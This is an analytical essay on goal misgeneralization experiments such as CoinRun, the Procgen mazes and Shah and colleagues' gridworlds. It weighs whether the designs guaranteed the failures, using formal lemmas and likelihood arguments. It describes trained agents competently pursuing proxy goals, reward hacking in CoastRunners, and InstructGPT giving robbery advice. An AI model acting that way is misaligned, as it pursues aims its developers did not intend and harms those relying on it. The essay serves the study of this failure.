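# Were the Goal Misgeneralization Results Built Into the Experiments?

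## The experiments and the terms they use

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in machine learning in which a trained system, facing situations unlike those in its training, keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues. They trained a software agent to play CoinRun, a small video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end, usually straight past the coin. People disagree on whether this result was informative. Critics point out that nothing in the training favoured the coin over the right-hand end, so the design all but guaranteed the result. Defenders answer that the design left open which of the two the agent would pursue, and that ordinary training is full of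 such coincidences. jbkjr (a co-author's username) and Langosco announced an early version on the forum LessWrong in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021). They wrote that the problem "may already seem obvious to many in this community", and hoped that the examples would persuade machine learning researchers outside it. Rohin Shah, who published his own examples the next year, replied that he was glad someone had finally run the experiments.

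### Reinforcement learning, goals and proxies

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system, or agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action, and from time to time receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The product is a policy: a rule, here stored in a neural network, that turns each observation into a choice of action. Formally, the reward is a function $R(s, a, s')$ of the current state, the action and the state that follows, and training searches for a policy $\pi$ with a high expected return

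$$V^R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right],$$

where $r_0$ is the reward that $R$ gives for the first step, $r_1$ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1 (Langosco and colleagues used 0.999), so reward that comes sooner counts for slightly more.

The designers pick a reward for achieving what they want, which is the intended goal. The training algorithm responds only to the reward that behaviour earns, so it can't distinguish between two goals that would earn the same reward in every situation that comes up. A proxy goal is a stand-in for the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a reward function that calls for much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations and radically different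 behaviour in some new ones. When the two goals earn the same reward in every training situation, they are perfectly correlated and the training is ambiguous.

Whether a particular situation can tell the goals apart has an exact definition too. Write $R$ for the intended goal, $\tilde{R}$ for the proxy and $\theta$ for one level of a game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the level non-distinguishing if

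$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi; \theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi; \theta),$$

that is, if every policy that does as well as possible by the proxy also does as well as possible by the intended goal. A maze with cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing between "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner". Put the cheese anywhere else and the level becomes a distinguishing one, because a mouse that heads for the corner now loses reward. However many non-distinguishing levels an agent plays, it never pays a price for chasing the proxy.

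The training distribution is the range of situations that training draws on, together with how often each one comes up. A level the agent has never played is still inside that distribution if the same generator produced it by the same rules. A situation is out of distribution if it is of a kind that training did not include, such as a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle. In such a situation, two goals that could not be distinguished by the agent's behaviour in training may lead to different behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes this possibility in its formal treatment.

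Inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to reach some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, determines which goal an agent follows when the training data leave this open. When someone draws a straight line through a few points, for example, infinitely many curves would also fit, and the preference for the line comes from the person drawing it. A neural network's preference comes from its architecture, its training algorithm and the kinds of feature it picks up most easily, and it is much harder to identify. Researchers are still working out how to predict it; *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how an agent's training history might predict its behaviour in new situations.

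Langosco and colleagues use the word "goal" for goal-directed behaviour. Their term "behavioral objective" means the reward that an agent appears to be optimizing, as judged from outside. In this sense, an agent has the goal of reaching the right-hand end if that description fits what it does across many levels. This does not imply that the network plans or contains anything like a stored picture of its destination. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a trained model itself searches for ways to achieve some objective.

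### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues informally define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent trained on a reward $R$ earns little of that reward out of distribution because it has kept its skills but seems to be using them to pursue some other reward $R'$. Their formal version compares how well a goal-directed "agent" and an undirected "device" explain the trained agent's path. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) classes that version as only semi-formal because it defines goal-directedness but not how low a reward must be to count as low.

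Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, named the failure and defined it more broadly. Under their definition, a system in a new setting still has the capabilities the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. A capability counts as present if a little further tuning would bring it out. The definition covers any learned system, including language models, whereas Langosco and colleagues write only about reinforcement learning agents. It is stricter in one respect, because it excludes an agent that can still run and jump but can no longer reach a coin in the middle of a level, even after some retraining. For their examples, Shah and colleagues required that the system behave well in training and badly afterwards, that it visibly keep its skills, and that some non-trivial goal describe its new behaviour.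 The five examples are a gridworld agent that keeps collecting shields after the monsters have gone, another that chops down trees faster than they grow back, a language model that asks needless questions before evaluating a sum, an agent that follows its partner to the wrong places, and the language model InstructGPT.

Both groups distinguish goal misgeneralization from failures caused by a wrong reward. jbkjr and Langosco hoped to match the vividness of the CoastRunners example, in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon hitting targets for points and never finished the race. The reward was at fault there because it was given for points, when the designers wanted the agent to finish. Shah and colleagues call this specification gaming, and others call it reward hacking. Langosco and colleagues tell the cases apart by looking at the score. An agent that exploits a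 faulty reward scores highly on that reward, while an agent that misgeneralizes scores badly on the reward that trained it. The CoinRun agent, for example, is rewarded for collecting coins but runs past them.

A capability failure is the more familiar way to do badly out of distribution. In their conference slides for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues illustrate it with the same game. If they leave the coin where it was but change the contrast of the picture the agent sees, the agent stops playing competently. The two kinds of failure have separate names because their consequences differ. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, whereas one that capably pursues the wrong objective can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad states. That argument concerns systems far more powerful than an agent that plays arcade games, and the experiments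 do not test it.

### CoinRun

OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* introduced CoinRun as a metric for how well an agent transfers its experience to novel situations. A version of the game later joined Procgen, a suite of games in which a program generates new levels so that an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few layouts. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the far left of the level. According to the 2023 paper *CoinRun*, a level ends when the agent touches lava or a monster, or after 1,000 time steps, and the agent gets a reward only for the coin.

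Langosco and colleagues set the coin's value at 10 and trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. They used Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm for training agents. The network took the pixels of the current frame as input and had no memory of earlier frames.

In the standard game, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" coincide. This overlap was already in the benchmark, which other people had built to study generalization. The experimenters changed the test, placing the coin at a random reachable spot.

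The trained agent generally ignored the coin there and went to the end of the level, with its skills intact. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, and the clips on their *Goal Misgeneralization* video page show an agent that still dodges monsters and obstacles, reaches the end, and stays in the level until time runs out with a reward of zero. They label those clips as cherry-picked and post randomly selected ones beside them. Jacob Hilton, a co-author of the Procgen benchmark, commented under the 2021 post that the agent was undoubtedly best described as trying to get to the end of the level.

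Saying that the agent "ignored" the coin is still a little too strong. An agent that runs through a level will hit some coins by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy would miss the coin if the coin were invisible to it. Their agent missed less often than that, even though the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. This surplus need not mean that the coin attracted the agent. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an independent retraining in which the standard agent also had a small surplus. A plausible explanation is that the agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, and so survived longer and touched more coins.

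The result also does not identify the proxy precisely. "Run to the right-hand end" and "run to the tall wall that faces left" both describe the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues say it is enough for their purposes that some plausible proxy exists, though they later ran experiments that favoured the first description. They trained other agents with the coin at a random position in some share of the levels, and the failure became rarer as that share grew.

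### Two mazes

In the Procgen maze game, the agent is a mouse and the reward is a piece of cheese placed at random in a newly generated maze. For their first maze experiment, Maze I, Langosco and colleagues used an idea from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and put the cheese in the upper right corner of every training maze. They then tested the agent with the cheese placed at random, as in the original game. The agent went to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese.

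In Maze I, unlike in CoinRun, the experimenters introduced the correlation themselves. The standard game scattered the cheese, and they removed that variety from training to create the ambiguity. A critic who says that they built the failure in therefore has a stronger case against Maze I than against CoinRun, where at most they chose a benchmark with a convenient flaw.

Both experiments tested whether the agent would pursue something it could see (a coin, a piece of cheese) or a position (the right, the upper right corner), and in both it pursued the position. In Maze II, position could not predict the reward, because the reward in training was a yellow diagonal line at a random place in the maze. At test time the maze held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the colour and the shape it knew. It occasionally got stuck in a corner but usually went for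 the yellow gem. Langosco and colleagues report a rate of 89% over 102 trials, excluding mazes in which the only way to the gem ran through the red line.

The 89% measures how consistently a trained agent preferred colour from one maze to the next, not whether a new training run would produce the same preference. Training involves chance at many points, and a number called the random seed fixes those chance elements, so experimenters can repeat a run and change only the seed. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across multiple random seeds.

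It is also less clear that anything went wrong in Maze II. No training maze contained a red line or a yellow gem, so the training reward did not specify how to rank them. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that if the designers meant the agent to collect lines and not gems, this is a case of goal misgeneralization. If they had meant it to collect yellow things, the same behaviour would have been a success. CoinRun does not have this ambiguity, because the coin is still present at test time, looks the same and gives a reward of 10. Maze II most clearly shows an inductive bias, a preference for colour over shape that the reward did not teach.

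### What has to hold for the failure to occur

Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Without that diversity, reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that memorize action sequences and fail when the level changes, which is a failure of capability. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but diverge from it at test time.

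The second condition follows more from logic than from experiment. The agent is assumed to have earned high reward in training, so whatever goal its behaviour fits must have correlated with the intended goal there. By definition it earns low reward at test, so the two goals must have diverged. The correlation can be imperfect, though, as in another experiment, Keys and Chests, where the proxy of collecting keys only roughly matched the intended goal of opening chests.

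They call the two conditions "by no means sufficient", since an agent in such a setting might still learn to pursue the coin. They also call both "quite weak", arguing that almost every real problem calls for diverse training and that complex environments are full of proxies. If that is right, the conditions hold nearly everywhere, and whether the failure occurs depends mostly on inductive bias. They expected the learned proxy to tend to be whatever is easier to learn than the intended goal, either because it relies on features that the network favours or because it brings reward more often along the way.

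## The case that the failures were built in

If inductive bias decides whether the failure occurs, the experimenters supplied everything else: the two goals, the tie between them, and the test levels that broke the tie. The complaint that they built the failures in starts there, and much of the evidence for it comes from their own writing. jbkjr and Langosco wrote in 2021 that they had made the CoinRun test levels "to induce" the failure, and Langosco and colleagues presented the published versions as experiments designed to demonstrate goal misgeneralization. Set out in steps, the complaint is:

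1. On every training level, an agent that pursues the proxy goal earns the same reward as one that pursues the intended goal.
2. The training algorithm changes the agent only in response to reward, so the reward cannot steer the agent towards one of these goals and away from the other.
3. The experimenters then pick test levels on which the two goals call for different behaviour. Training has stopped by this point, so the agent cannot learn from its mistakes.
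4. On those levels, a skilled agent that pursues the proxy earns little of the intended reward.
5. So a competent agent that came out of training with the proxy goal has to fail, and has to fail in exactly the way that the definition of goal misgeneralization describes.

None of these steps depends on anything specific to neural networks. A critic can therefore say that someone could have predicted, without running the experiment, that the agent would run past the coin as it does in the video. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, by Du, Neyshabur and colleagues, had also already described the general hazard of agents that "mistakenly correlate reward with certain spurious features" of what they observe, and had introduced artificial benchmarks for studying them.

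### One level, two goals

Suppose a CoinRun level takes 150 time steps to cross and the coin stands against the end wall, as it does on every training level. One way to score a run is to give 10 points for touching the coin, which is the reward Langosco and colleagues used. Another is to give 10 points for reaching the right-hand end, which is the proxy. With their discount factor of 0.999, 10 points after 150 steps are worth $10 \times 0.999^{150}$, or about 8.6, at the start of the level. The test level in the table has the coin on a ledge 60 steps in, above the route to the end.

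| Level | What the agent does | Score for "reach the coin" | Score for "go right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Crosses in 150 steps | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Training | Dawdles and crosses in 400 steps | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Training | Falls into lava | 0 | 0 |
| Test | Climbs to the coin in 60 steps, which ends the level | 9.4 | 0 |
| Test | Runs under the coin to the end in 150 steps | 0 | 8.6 |

On the training level, the two scores agree for good runs, slow runs and runs in which the agent dies. The agent reaches the coin and the end of the level at almost the same moment, and touching the coin ends the level, so no one can see what the agent would have done next.

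Suppose a second team trains the same network on the same levels with the same random seed, and the only change is that the agent gets the 10 points for reaching the end. Its rewards match the first team's at every step of training, so the two teams finish with identical agents. That agent cannot meet both teams' goals on the test level, so at least one team will have to report a failure, whatever the agent has learned.

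The tie guarantees only this. Either team could be disappointed, or both could be if the agent falls into the lava. In the actual experiment, the team that wanted the coin was disappointed.

### The formal version

Korbinian Friedl, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in June 2026. Their paper, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, is about getting AI systems to report honestly what they know, but its treatment of goals applies to trained agents in general. They describe the training environment by a causal diagram $\mathcal{M}^*$, which records the variables in it and how they influence one another, together with a set $\mathcal{S}$ of distributions that training may draw on. In CoinRun, "the coin is always at the right-hand end" would be one such distribution. Write $U$ for the training objective and $\tilde{U}$ for some other goal. The environment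 is ambiguous between them if, for every distribution $\sigma$ in $\mathcal{S}$,

$$\arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*_\sigma}[U] = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*_\sigma}[\tilde{U}].$$

Throughout training, that is, the best policies for one goal are exactly the best policies for the other.

The definition is slightly stricter than the one Abdel Sadek and colleagues use for a non-distinguishing level, which requires only that every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. For example, a maze might have two pieces of cheese equally far from the mouse, where reaching either one counts as success. If the proxy is "go to the left-hand cheese", the level is non-distinguishing, because every policy that is best for the proxy also achieves the intended goal. The reverse does not hold, because a mouse that goes to the right-hand cheese achieves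 the intended goal but fails the proxy. The one-way condition is enough for their purpose, because such a level never penalizes an agent for chasing the proxy.

Friedl and colleagues add a condition about situations outside training. Two goals diverge substantially if there is some distribution under which every policy that is best for $\tilde{U}$ does very badly by $U$, though they set no figure for "very badly". Lemma 1 combines the two conditions. If a training method may output any agent that behaves optimally throughout training, and the environment is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde{U}$, then the method may output an agent that misgeneralizes, optimizing $\tilde{U}$ in new situations.

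The proof uses an agent that behaves optimally by $\tilde{U}$ both in training and outside it. Because the environment is ambiguous, this agent also behaves optimally by $U$ throughout training, so the method may output it. Because the goals diverge, in some new situation the agent does very badly by $U$ while competently pursuing $\tilde{U}$.

The lemma that Friedl and colleagues label "Impossibility" rules out a guarantee of getting the right goal. The proof needs only one bad agent among the permitted ones, and it doesn't count the permitted agents or estimate how likely any of them is. By the same reasoning, the method may output an agent that behaves optimally by $U$ everywhere, since that agent also does as well as possible in training. This argument doesn't show that the bad agent is the likelier of the two.

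The "may" in the lemma's conclusion comes from the "may" in its assumption, and real training methods need not satisfy that assumption. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may output either one, so indifference depends partly on what the developers know. If they knew that their network reliably learned to pursue coins rather than positions, the method would not be indifferent and the lemma would not apply.

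Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary reinforcement learning. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share after deployment, and let $C$ be an amount of return that a policy that is optimal for the proxy can lose on any such level. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and, to allow for imperfect training, accept any policy whose average training return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one accepted policy is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best possible intended return there.

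They classify the set-ups of Langosco and colleagues as cases with $\alpha = 0$, where the condition holds even when $\varepsilon = 0$. A longer training run or a better optimizer would not remove the problem, because a policy that runs to the end of the level is already perfect in training. But this theorem is also about which policies are among those accepted. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that they characterize the possibility of the failure "rather than modeling inductive bias".

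Langosco and colleagues concede most of this for their own experiments. They write that in CoinRun and the mazes the link between state and reward is underspecified (their word for this kind of ambiguity), which makes goal misgeneralization "unavoidable if the inductive biases" of the algorithms do not match the intended behaviour. A critic can fairly quote the word "unavoidable", but the claim is conditional, and the ambiguity alone does not show that the condition holds.

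Langosco and colleagues also compare their problem with one from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches an agent and tries to work out what reward it is pursuing. Researchers have long known that the observer may be unable to tell, and in 2016 Amin and Singh separated two reasons for this. Some reward functions, such as rescaled copies of one another, rank every policy alike. Others call for different behaviour, but only in situations the observer has not watched. For example, someone who has only seen a person walk down a corridor to a coin at the far end cannot tell whether the person wants the coin or the end of the corridor, and watching more walks down the same corridor would not help. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can arise in the same way, when situations that separate the two goals appear only at test time.

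The parallel supports the critic because it makes the ambiguity look like an old problem in a new setting. But an observer who cannot tell two rewards apart can decline to guess, while a trained agent has to act on a test level. If both goals earned the same reward in training, the agent will still break the tie in some way, and the reward cannot explain which way.

### The stipulated goal in Maze II

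A CoinRun test level still contains the object that the agent was rewarded for reaching in training. A Maze II test level does not, so the agent's preference for the yellow gem over the red line is a failure only if the designers wanted lines of any color. A harsher complaint is that if they wanted only yellow lines, the test maze had no right answer.

Goal misgeneralization requires a low reward at test time, and in Maze II that reward depends entirely on which goal the designers say they had. If the agent had gone for the red line, a designer who wanted yellow things would have called that a failure. Someone who can name the intended goal after seeing the result can therefore get a failure from Maze II whichever object the agent goes for, so the charge that the failure was built in is correct for this experiment.

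Langosco and colleagues allow for this in their 2022 paper, but the 2021 version was less careful. In that version, an agent trained on a yellow gem had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and it almost always took the star. jbkjr and Langosco counted this among their four demonstrations of the failure, though they also wrote that the training reward had no straightforward generalization there. (The gem matched the training object's shape in one version and its colour in the other, and the agent followed colour both times, so it was not simply drawn to gems.) In a comment on the 2021 post, adamShimi asked whether they could get the agent to follow shape instead, perhaps by adding objects of the same colour and different shapes. If those objects had appeared in training without earning reward, the training would have contained some evidence of what the designers wanted, and a preference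 for colour would have been a mistake by the designers' own standard.

The InstructGPT example in *Goal Misgeneralization* has a related weakness. OpenAI trained this language model to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it will give detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. It looks as if the model is competently doing something that would have earned a low reward. However, the people who scored its answers in training were told to put helpfulness ahead of the other two aims, so an answer about robbery may have earned a high reward, in which case the fault would lie in the reward. The researchers asked InstructGPT's developers, who guessed that some scorers would have rated such answers highly and others poorly. *Goal Misgeneralization* suggests settling the matter by asking how the scorers would have reacted to a polite refusal. That question has an answer in principle, whereas for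 the gem in Maze II there are no scorers to ask and we have only the designers' word.

### How the gridworld examples came to work

Shah and colleagues describe three of their five examples as hand-designed. One is Monster Gridworld, a small grid on which an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but each one destroys a monster on contact and is used up. The agent trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. It was then tested in 200-step episodes. Late in these episodes it had often destroyed all the monsters, so the best policy was to collect only apples, but it kept collecting shields.

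The team later recalled that they knew from the start which mechanism they wanted to show, and that they adjusted the set-up repeatedly before the results were clean. In one early version, the agent learned to run away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so they made the monsters faster than the agent. In another, the agent moved more or less at random and never learned to plan a path. They think the cause was probably a grid so crowded with apples and shields that planning brought little benefit, and that they fixed it by using fewer objects or a bigger grid.

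In Tree Gridworld, the agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly as fewer remain. It began as a never-ending version of the monster game, but the team could not find a learning algorithm that worked on that version, and the agent usually did not even learn to collect shields. They removed the shields, and the simpler game showed a similar failure after a little more tuning. The third hand-designed example, in which a language model asks unnecessary questions before doing a sum, worked straight away.

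They also tried several ideas that never became good enough to publish. One was that a language model that had been summarizing news articles might learn to value stating real-world facts, and might then invent some when summarizing essays that contained none. The model did sometimes make up facts, but overall it seemed to be behaving oddly rather than competently pursuing a goal, so they left the result out.

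This account weakens the experiments in one respect. The team kept adjusting until the effect appeared and dropped the attempts in which it did not, so the published examples cannot show how often the failure occurs. A claim about frequency would need a count of the dropped attempts, and there is none. But Shah and colleagues claim only that the failure can occur, and searching for examples is a reasonable way to support that.

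In another respect, the account weakens the critic's case. If the design had guaranteed the failure, the first version of Monster Gridworld would have shown it, but the early versions produced one agent that ran away and another that wandered. Each adjustment helped create one of the two conditions that Langosco and colleagues call necessary. Faster monsters made shields useful, so collecting them was correlated with high reward in training. A less crowded grid gave the agent a reason to become competent. Neither change determined what the agent would do once the monsters were gone, although the team did stop adjusting when they got a result they liked.

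### What each design fixes and what it leaves open

The table below covers the experiments of Langosco and colleagues (CoinRun, the mazes, and Keys and Chests) and all those in *Goal Misgeneralization* except InstructGPT, whose training was not set up as an experiment of this kind. In Keys and Chests, the agent needs a key to open each chest and earns reward only for chests. In Cultural Transmission, the agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start, alongside a partner it can follow. The third column always lists the possible outcomes in the same order: pursuit of the intended goal, pursuit of the proxy, a mixture, and incompetence.

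| Experiment | What the design fixes | What the agent could still have done | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end in training, at a random place in the test | Seek out the coin; run to the end; run to the end but turn aside for a nearby coin; die or get stuck | Ran to the end, usually past the coin |
| Maze I | Cheese in the upper right corner in training, at a random place in the test | Find the cheese; go to the corner; go to the corner unless the cheese is close; get lost | Went to the corner |
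| Maze II | A yellow line in training, a yellow gem and a red line in the test | Prefer the line; prefer the gem; show no steady preference; get stuck (which of the first two counts as intended is up to the designers) | Preferred the gem and occasionally got stuck |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys in training, twice as many keys as chests in the test | Take only the keys it needs; collect keys and ignore chests; do some of both; get lost | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |
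| Monster Gridworld | Training episodes too short for the monsters to run out, a test long enough for it | Switch to apples; go on preferring shields as before; switch partly; wander | Switched partly |
| Tree Gridworld | Reward for each tree, slower regrowth when few are left, learning that never stops | Chop sustainably from the start; chop as fast as possible; ease off when trees are scarce, but too little; never learn to chop | Cut down almost everything, then learned to chop sustainably |
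| Evaluating Expressions | Ten worked examples with exactly two unknowns each, a test with none to three | Ask only about unknowns; always ask something first; ask needlessly some of the time; answer nonsense | With no unknowns, asked a needless question such as "What's 6?" |
| Cultural Transmission | A partner that knows the right order in training, one that takes a wrong order in the test | Notice the penalties and explore; keep following; follow for a while, then explore; get stuck | Kept following and did far worse than a random policy |

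Every row has more than one possible ending, so Langosco and colleagues are right that their two conditions do not guarantee the failure. The best evidence that the CoinRun agent could have learned to seek the coin is that similar agents did so when the experimenters varied the coin's position in as few as 2% of the training levels. This shows that the network can learn the intended goal, but a defender of the experiment would also like to know whether it had a serious chance of doing so when the coin was always in the same place, and the result does not show that.

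Two of the rows do not fit the numbered argument. In Monster Gridworld, the agent collects some apples in training and earns reward for them, but it never earns reward for picking up a shield. Shah and colleagues note that the information needed to tell the goals apart was therefore present, so the premise of equal reward is false there. In Keys and Chests, the tie is only approximate. The argument also assumes that one goal or the other wins outright, but both tests produced a mixture of the two behaviours. Langosco and colleagues describe the Keys and Chests agent as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". A critic can still say that training punished the proxy too lightly to matter, but how light is too light depends on the learning method and cannot be settled by logic.

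In Evaluating Expressions, the worked examples fit more than two goals. Every example contained two unknowns, so "always ask two questions" would have fitted them perfectly. But the model asked the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns and went wrong only when there were none. Asking about the unknowns and asking at least one question before answering produce the same behavior whenever there is an unknown, so only the sums with no unknowns separate these two goals. The prompt had also told the model to give the value once it knew all the variables, which makes the intended goal less of a stipulation than in Maze II.

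Cultural Transmission is the hardest case for the critic. Shah and colleagues used an agent that other researchers had trained for their own purposes, and by their account it needed no adjusting. They did choose a harsh test, in which the agent's partner always visits the spheres in a wrong order. But the agent could observe its own reward at every step, and it kept following its partner as the penalties mounted. It is therefore wrong to say that the agent had no way to detect its mistake, though a critic can fairly reply that training had never given it a partner it should not follow.

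The critic argues that a competent agent that learned the proxy must fail. To conclude that the agent was bound to fail, the critic must also assume that the network was bound to learn the proxy. This assumption is somewhat plausible for CoinRun. jbkjr and Langosco suggested that moving as far right as possible is easier than finding a coin, and someone could have said so before the experiment. But the assumption is still a guess about how networks learn, and it does not apply to every case. For example, nobody could have told from the design of Maze II whether the agent would follow colour or shape.

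## What an expected result can still show

If the critic is right about CoinRun, most people who understood the set-up would have predicted that the agent would run to the right-hand end. That would not undermine the aim of jbkjr and Langosco, who set out to produce examples of a failure that they and many of their readers already believed in. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of related concerns back to at least 2016. They took Keys and Chests from a 2019 proposal by Matthew Barnett and Maze I from a 2020 proposal by Hubinger. Nobody had yet run such an experiment, and in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey claimed only to provide the "first explicit empirical demonstrations" of the failure.

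A defender can therefore grant much of the criticism and still think the experiments were worth running, partly because they showed that the failure exists in trained networks. Until then the case for it rested on argument, and it was unclear whether the agent's skills would survive the change. A network that had only ever seen the coin beside the end wall might have frozen or run into a monster when the coin appeared on a ledge, which would have been a capability failure. In his comment on the 2021 post, Shah said he especially liked the CoinRun example because it showed so clearly that the capabilities were robust and the objective was not. One clear case is enough to show that the failure exists, even if the experimenters spent a long time looking for it.

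The examples also helped make the concept more precise. jbkjr and Langosco had used "behavioral objective" informally and wrote that a more rigorous version was desirable. David Krueger joined the project after the preprint came out and proposed the formal definition in the 2022 paper. By then the team had also replaced its original name for the failure, "objective robustness failure", with Shah's term, partly to avoid confusion with faulty rewards.

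The stated purpose was to persuade outsiders, and jbkjr and Langosco especially had in mind researchers who study robustness in unfamiliar situations. Neel Nanda, another commenter, thought the videos were the best tool for this. He suggested clips of five to ten seconds showing the agent in training and then in the test, because the CoastRunners clip had been so funny and easy to share. It is hard to tell how well this worked. The commenters were LessWrong readers, who were used to such ideas, so their approval is weak evidence of how outsiders reacted. The paper appeared the following year at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, so reviewers thought it worth publishing, but that doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind.

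The experiments also gave other people something to work on, as jbkjr and Langosco had hoped, and led to points that no one could have raised about an argument on paper. Jacob Hilton noticed that in one analysis the network had learned on the original CoinRun, while the levels with the moved coin came from the slightly different Procgen version. The test was therefore more unfamiliar to the network than the researchers had realized, and he suggested ways to separate the effects. adamShimi asked why agents died or got stuck more often when more of their training levels had randomly placed coins. He guessed that such agents learn that running right is not enough before they can do anything more complicated competently.

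### Illustration and test

An experiment called a "demonstration" can be an illustration or a test. In an illustration, a defined phenomenon occurs, and no serious rival view had denied that it would. In a test, rival views gave the possible outcomes different probabilities beforehand. The same run of an agent can illustrate one claim and test another, so whether it is an illustration or a test depends on the claim it is used to support.

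In experimental economics, Robert Sugden's *Experiments as exhibits and experiments as tests* (2005) draws a similar distinction between tests of theories and "exhibits", designs that reliably produce a surprising regularity. In the endowment effect, for example, someone who would rather have 50 cents than a mug may refuse to sell the mug for less than a dollar once they own it. Sugden argues that good practice differs between exhibits and tests, partly because successful exhibits tend to have several causal mechanisms behind them.

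The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2008), in *Some Methodological Issues in Experimental Economics*, defends searching for a design that works. Jean Perrin tried 50 substances before he found a suitable one for his experiments on Brownian motion, and researchers tried many kinds of animal before finding that the New Zealand rabbit showed the birth defects thalidomide was known to cause. These searches don't count against the final designs. By this standard, Shah and colleagues did nothing wrong in adjusting Monster Gridworld until it worked, provided they claim only that the final set-up produces the behaviour.

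She is more demanding when researchers use an exhibit to support an explanation. If they designed the explanation to fit the exhibit, further runs of the same exhibit will fit it too, even if it is false. For example, jbkjr and Langosco suggested that the CoinRun agent runs right because "move right" is such a simple policy. A hundred more agents running right on the same levels would fit this suggestion, but also the idea that the network is bad at noticing small objects. Supporting one explanation over the other would require an experiment in which they lead to different predictions.

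### One agent, ten agents

Suppose one researcher thinks that networks like the CoinRun agent strongly prefer positions to objects, and gives a probability of 0.9 that a newly trained agent will run past the coin to the right-hand end. Another thinks the agent is equally likely to do this or not, and gives 0.5. (These figures are invented.) They train one agent, and it does so. The result favours the strong-preference view by the ratio of the two probabilities, $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$, which is weak evidence. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should now give the strong-preference view a probability of about 64%.

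If they train ten agents independently and all ten go right, the ratios multiply:

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^{10} = 1.8^{10} \approx 357.$$

An agent that goes for the coin counts the other way, by $0.5/0.1$, or 5 to 1.

| Agents out of ten that go right | Which view the result favours | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Strong preference | 357 to 1 |
| 9 | Strong preference | 40 to 1 |
| 8 | Strong preference | 4.4 to 1 |
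| 7 | Toss-up | 2 to 1 |

Ten agents trained with different random seeds count as ten independent trials if the second researcher's "toss-up" means that each run could go either way. But he might mean that he doesn't know which way this kind of network tends to go, though he expects every run to go the same way. He then gives a probability of 0.5 to all ten agents going right. If his colleague's 0.9 is also a guess about the network as a whole, the ratio stays at 1.8 however many seeds they try. They would learn more by changing the network or the game. Langosco and colleagues report consistent behaviour across seeds, which suggests that extra runs of one set-up provide less evidence than their number implies.

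Even 357 to 1 compares only two views. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, warns against treating such a ratio as strong evidence for the favoured view when the two don't cover all the possibilities. In an example she takes from her opponents, a single white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so favours "90% of swans are white" by an infinite ratio, but it hardly rules out that 30% or 60% are white. She holds that data warrant a claim only if they agree with it and the test would very probably have given a worse fit if the claim were false.

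This requirement separates two conclusions someone might draw from ten agents going right, that more than half of such agents go right and that at least 90% do. The first has passed a severe test, because ten in a row would have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening if the true share were a half or less. But if the true share were just under 90%, ten in a row would still happen about 35% of the time, so the experiment had a poor chance of showing that the second conclusion was wrong. The data therefore support the first researcher's general idea much better than her figure.

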